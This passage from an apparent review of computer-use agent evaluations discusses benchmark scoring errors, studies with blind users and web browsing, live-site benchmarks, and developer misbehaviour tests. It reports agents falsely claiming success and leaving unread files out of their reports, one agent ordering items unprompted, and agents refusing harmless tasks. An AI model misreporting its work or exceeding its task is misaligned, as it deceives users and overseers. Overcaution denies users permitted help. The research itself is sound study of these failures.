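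The agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, but its success rate was 80.3%, so users learned almost nothing from them. Claims by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, were a little more informative: they were right 44.9% of the time, compared with a success rate of 32.1%.

The agent often had signs that something was wrong. In one failed run, it wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. The model may instead treat "done" as the normal way to end a run, but their data, which come from one system on one benchmark, can't confirm this.

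False completion was less common on LegacyWorld. The three Claude models and Kimi K2.5 together had 37 runs that weren't valid successes, and they reported success in 19 of them, about half. The software around those agents gave them an explicit way to stop when the screen wasn't as expected, which may have helped. But Kumar and colleagues' agent also had a way to declare failure, and the models and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show why the rate was lower on LegacyWorld.

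An evaluator also has to look for what an agent's report leaves out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. These agents didn't work through a screen, but an omission can mislead in the expense report example too. The second agent could truthfully say "I entered all the details and attached the receipt" and still mislead the user.

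### Wrong verdicts

All of these measurements depend on the evaluator being right about the final state. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong. For another five runs, there wasn't enough evidence to decide. In 16 of the 23, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery. An agent that correctly reported this would still have scored zero.

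With 150 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. On the 104 shared runs, the rate of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. There is good evidence that wrong verdicts are common enough to matter, but the exact rate is uncertain.

Successes wrongly marked as failures lower a good agent's score only slightly. If an agent is marked as failing 17% of tasks and 15% of those failures are really successes, its score should be about 2.6 points higher. Such errors also have a limited effect on Kumar and colleagues' result. At the same 15% rate, about 11 of their 71 failures would really be successes. Even if the agent had correctly claimed success in all 11, it would have made false claims of success in 53 of the remaining 60.

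Dong and colleagues looked only at runs scored as failures, so they can't say how often benchmarks pass runs that should fail. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked both passes and failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. It found no wrong passes, but two reviewers agreed that 34 runs had been wrongly scored as failures. In one of these, the agent had changed the browser's language to Korean with a shell command instead of through the settings.

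OSWorld's checking programs therefore seem too strict, but those of other benchmarks can be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that included the checking programs of Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks. Of the faults it found, 91 made a program too lenient and 29 too strict. A single line of code that did nothing could satisfy one program.

Of the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed as genuine, 36 came from repeating an action that had no effect, which was the most common cause. Only 8 came from stopping too early. In one of the 36 runs, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A program can find most of these repetitions by looking for identical actions on an unchanged screen, but it must allow for pages that are still loading.

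For robustness tests, the worst case is a checking program that the redesign has broken. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks before an update and 80% after it, but the program checks the old location for results and rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The measured success rate after the update is 72%, and the robustness ratio is 0.80 instead of 0.89. The checking program causes 8 of the 18 points of apparent loss. A tester can detect this by having a person complete some of the tasks on the new version and running the checking program on the results.

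## Observation of agents in real use

Studies of real users can show which problems arise on their own, whereas in most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what would go wrong. Causes are harder to identify in these studies because there is usually no undisturbed version of the same task for comparison.

### Three weeks with eight blind users

In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues had eight blind people use an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks. Blind people usually work with a screen reader, which reads an interface aloud piece by piece, so an agent that finds the right control could save them a lot of effort. The agent, OLLA, ran on GPT-5. It received a screenshot and a text description of the controls at every step, and told the user aloud what it had done.

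The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word and Excel. Many were short, such as changing the font to Arial and the size to 14. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at 13.2%. It finished an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps in the partly completed commands.

Four annotators labelled what went wrong, and a run can have several labels. The last two rows of the table cover only the 431 partly completed commands, while the other rows cover all 597 unsuccessful ones.

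| Problem | GPT-5's runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action that doesn't fit the screen | 147 of 597 | Looking for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab |
| Control hidden behind a menu or dialog | 128 of 597 | Stopping at the largest table the visible grid allows |
| Familiar procedure in the wrong place | 102 of 597 | Following Word's steps in OneNote |
| Default option instead of the requested one | 68 of 597 | Choosing a flat pie chart instead of a 3D one |
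| Losing track of earlier context | 61 of 597 | Forgetting which sheet was open before |
| Dropping a requirement | 89 of 431 | Changing the font but not its size |
| Not knowing when to stop | 76 of 431 | Adding one new sheet after another |

Mistakes involving familiar procedures most closely match the laboratory results on redesigns and unfamiliar apps. In one run, the agent looked for Word's comment command under the Review tab, where Microsoft's instructions put it, although the command was visible under Home. Pop-ups appear only as one of several reasons for losing context, so ordinary menus and dialogs seem to have caused more trouble than interruptions. This inference is rough because the annotators labelled the agent's mistakes and not the events that led to them.

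In another run, the agent wrongly told the user that Word had no setting for custom margins. A blind user would have to search the menus with a screen reader to discover the error, so stopping there was less safe than it looks.

The 52.5% success rate covers only the tasks participants chose to attempt. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after it had failed a few times, which would raise the rate. The researchers also encouraged participants to issue at least ten commands a day, so they may have issued a few mainly to reach that number. The published confidence interval, 49.8% to 55.3%, treats the commands as independent, but they came from eight people and amount to 304 distinct tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

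### The same commands with four other models

Kodandaram and colleagues then gave the same commands to four other models, opening a fresh copy of the application each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of the commands, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B 39.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B 37.9%. Like GPT-5, all four partly completed about a third of the commands, so the weaker models' lower completion rates came mainly from more outright failures.

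This compares the four models fairly with each other, but less fairly with GPT-5, which had worked on the participants' own computers. The four models started in a fresh application, with no half-finished documents or forgotten dialogs. Running GPT-5 again under the same clean conditions would have shown how much the everyday state of the participants' computers had reduced its performance, and would have been close to a paired experiment with naturally occurring disturbances.

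The researchers report that GPT-5's lead over Claude is not statistically significant, with a McNemar statistic of 3.25. That number is hard to believe. Given GPT-5's lead of 51 commands, it implies that one model succeeded where the other failed on about 800 commands. If the models' results were independent, there would be only about 630 such commands, and there should be even fewer because hard commands tend to be hard for both. With 630 or fewer, the lead would be significant.

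### What people reported about browsing agents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of products in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They analysed 221 Reddit posts about agents going wrong and interviewed 14 users, most of whom worked or studied in technical fields. They sorted the failures into four stages.

| Stage | What went wrong | Example |
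|---|---|---|
| Input | Setting up, understanding and planning | A request for a spreadsheet led to a survey |
| Action | Operating the interface | The agent missed buttons that appeared for only a few seconds |
| Output | Accuracy and usefulness of the result | The agent chose flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th |
| Feedback | Correcting errors, speed and cost | The agent kept entering and leaving a settings menu |

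Several of these failures closely match the laboratory findings. One user's agent got stuck in pop-up windows, and other users' agents repeated the same steps until they had used up the paid allowance. One agent accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage.

One post reports that an agent ordered two items without notifying the user. The study doesn't specify the agent, the items or whether the user had allowed it to buy anything. The agent exceeded its task if the user had asked only for a search. If the user had asked for one item, the agent may have repeated a click when a page loaded slowly. A confirmation step before payment would guard against both errors.

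Users coped by writing longer instructions, watching the agent and taking over at risky moments. Some limited its spending or running time, ran it on a separate device or gave it invented personal data. Others kept it away from sensitive documents. These precautions take effort. One interviewee had to solve a captcha every time the agent booked tickets, and some users felt that with so many confirmations they might as well do the task themselves.

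The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers kept only posts about problems. Some of those posts describe fears instead of events, and at least two mention the same incident. The study also misses failures that users never noticed. The agents are also old. One user reported that a task took two hours instead of three minutes, a complaint that may be much rarer with today's faster models.

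### Users' own tasks on identical computers

In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, users supplied the tasks but the researchers supplied the computers. A test worked like this:

1. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu and one of more than 600 starting set-ups, and can add files or open websites.
2. The user writes a task.
3. Two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines.
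4. The user watches both, says whether each succeeded and votes for the better one.

After filtering, 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained. The 1,058 users included 821 paid crowd workers. To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers gave each agent a strength β, such that

P(A beats B) = e^(β_A) / (e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)).

On the Elo scale used in chess, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points and GPT-5 had 1002, which means that users would prefer Claude in about 72% of comparisons between the two.

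The researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks often overestimate agents. Their best example is CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click. It solves about 60% of OSWorld-Verified tasks but succeeded on only 41.8% of users' tasks, often because it wrote code for tasks that needed a few clicks. The 41.8% is based on 110 votes and has a 95% Wilson interval of 33% to 51%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

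Users judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct on 52.3% of their tasks, although it solves only about 36% of OSWorld-Verified, so users' tasks weren't harder for every agent. The tasks differed from the benchmark's, and correctness was judged by users, who may miss errors that a checking program would catch. The agents ranked differently on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on those that didn't, and UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on the similar ones.

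Users' instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. Many agents guessed instead of asking. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because the strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4, was also among the better agents at asking questions.

Correctness mattered most to users, but in a study of 100 selected cases they sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making good progress or trying to correct itself. Speed had no consistent effect on their preferences when both agents succeeded, but the people in the interview study cared about it a great deal, perhaps because they were waiting for results they needed.

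### Live websites as a natural experiment

Live websites change over time, so a benchmark that uses them contains disturbances that no researcher chose. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from the 2023 Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions. *WebForge* (2026) cites another check in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. The 47% figure covers a longer period and includes tasks that an agent might still complete by a new route.

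Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge the results. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed about 30%. Some developers had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark, but much of the gap comes from WebVoyager's easier tasks. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a WebVoyager sample but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample.

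Failed runs were longer than successful ones, mainly because agents repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups. Operator's most common error, found in 57.7% of its failures, was leaving out a filter or sorting option or applying the wrong one.

A tester would have to run the same agent on the same tasks at two dates to isolate the effect of changes to a website. Ishmam and Marino consider this impractical because large changes take a long time and the correct answers may change along with the design. They also expect websites to block automated visitors more strictly.

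The tasks also change. The maintainers' log for *Online-Mind2Web* lists 46 tasks replaced between November 2025 and January 2026, about 15% of the benchmark, some because of captchas. A comparison between a new agent's score in 2026 and Operator's in 2025 therefore involves different agents, changed websites and some different tasks. Replacing tasks that have become impossible keeps the benchmark usable, but it also removes cases in which an agent should notice the change, stop and report it.

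Evaluators also disagree about which tasks to remove. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises one company for dropping 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible when many were only difficult, and another for rewriting tasks in ways that made them easier. In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% after the researchers removed 107 that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network. The automatic judge had accepted the agent's answers on 17 of those 107, so either some of those tasks were possible or the judge was wrong.

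*RMSWeb* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing all its models in the same period, so their results can be compared with one another but not with earlier results. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. It lists GPT-5 at both 42.3% and 32.0%, apparently from single runs with different agent frameworks.

### Orders and bookings on live sites

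Most live benchmarks only test whether agents can find information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job, on 144 live platforms. A program intercepts the final request, so the agent works on the real site but no order goes through.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks, Qwen 3.5 26.1% and GPT-5.4 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the runs, but human reviewers reached similar scores (34.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4), so bias in the judge can't explain the gap between the two.

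The failures include sites blocking the agent as a bot, agents refusing harmless tasks and agents stopping before the last step. Only some of these show a lack of skill. One blind participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important", yet an agent that paused before placing an order would fail ClawBench. GPT-5.4 also failed nearly all of LegacyWorld's workflows without doing damage, so excessive caution may explain part of its low score on ClawBench too. If the user has already approved the order, stopping short is still a failure, but a much less harmful one than ordering the wrong thing.

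### What a developer reports

Developers' own documents give more recent figures, but not from ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of unwanted outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An additional automatic review lowered Astra's rate to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%.

The improvement from Sol to Astra is large, and the effect of the review suggests that a check outside the model can prevent many harmful actions. But OpenAI picked the tasks because they were difficult in this way, so the 2.4% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra causes trouble for a typical user. It also doesn't show how many failures came from a changed page, a window that appeared late or a misunderstood instruction.

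OpenAI also reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that Astra often works at "superhuman speed" and describes the demonstration video as staged.

### Is computer use solved?

Furze argues in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that computer use is solved "for the most part". The claim rests on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Furze's own work, which includes updating a website and course materials and doing business administration. Two months earlier, Steelman Labs argued the opposite in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), relying mainly on results from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which fully completed at most 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's long workflows. It also cited a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam.

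The disagreement arises partly because the sources date from different times. Claude Fable 5.1 has since completed about twice as many of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, although on Anthropic's modified version, and OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, possibly with different scoring. Steelman Labs calls larger models and more tokens a dead end, but that looks doubtful after such fast progress. The company is also developing a rival approach that uses a separate fast model for clicking and dragging.

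Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the graphical interface in most tasks, while XLANG Lab reported this in a third of runs. To book a hotel suite, for example, GPT-5.5 found the site's internal API and sent the reservation there directly.

The two also have different work in mind: Furze describes everyday jobs in which an experienced user can see when something goes wrong and step in, while Steelman Labs is concerned with long workflows that an agent must finish alone. The newest models are probably very useful for the first kind of work while still failing more than half of the second. But a failure rate can't be estimated from one enthusiast's experience, and the studies with ordinary users tested much older models. The most useful evidence now would be a diary study with Astra or Fable that also records the tasks people give up on or don't dare to hand over.
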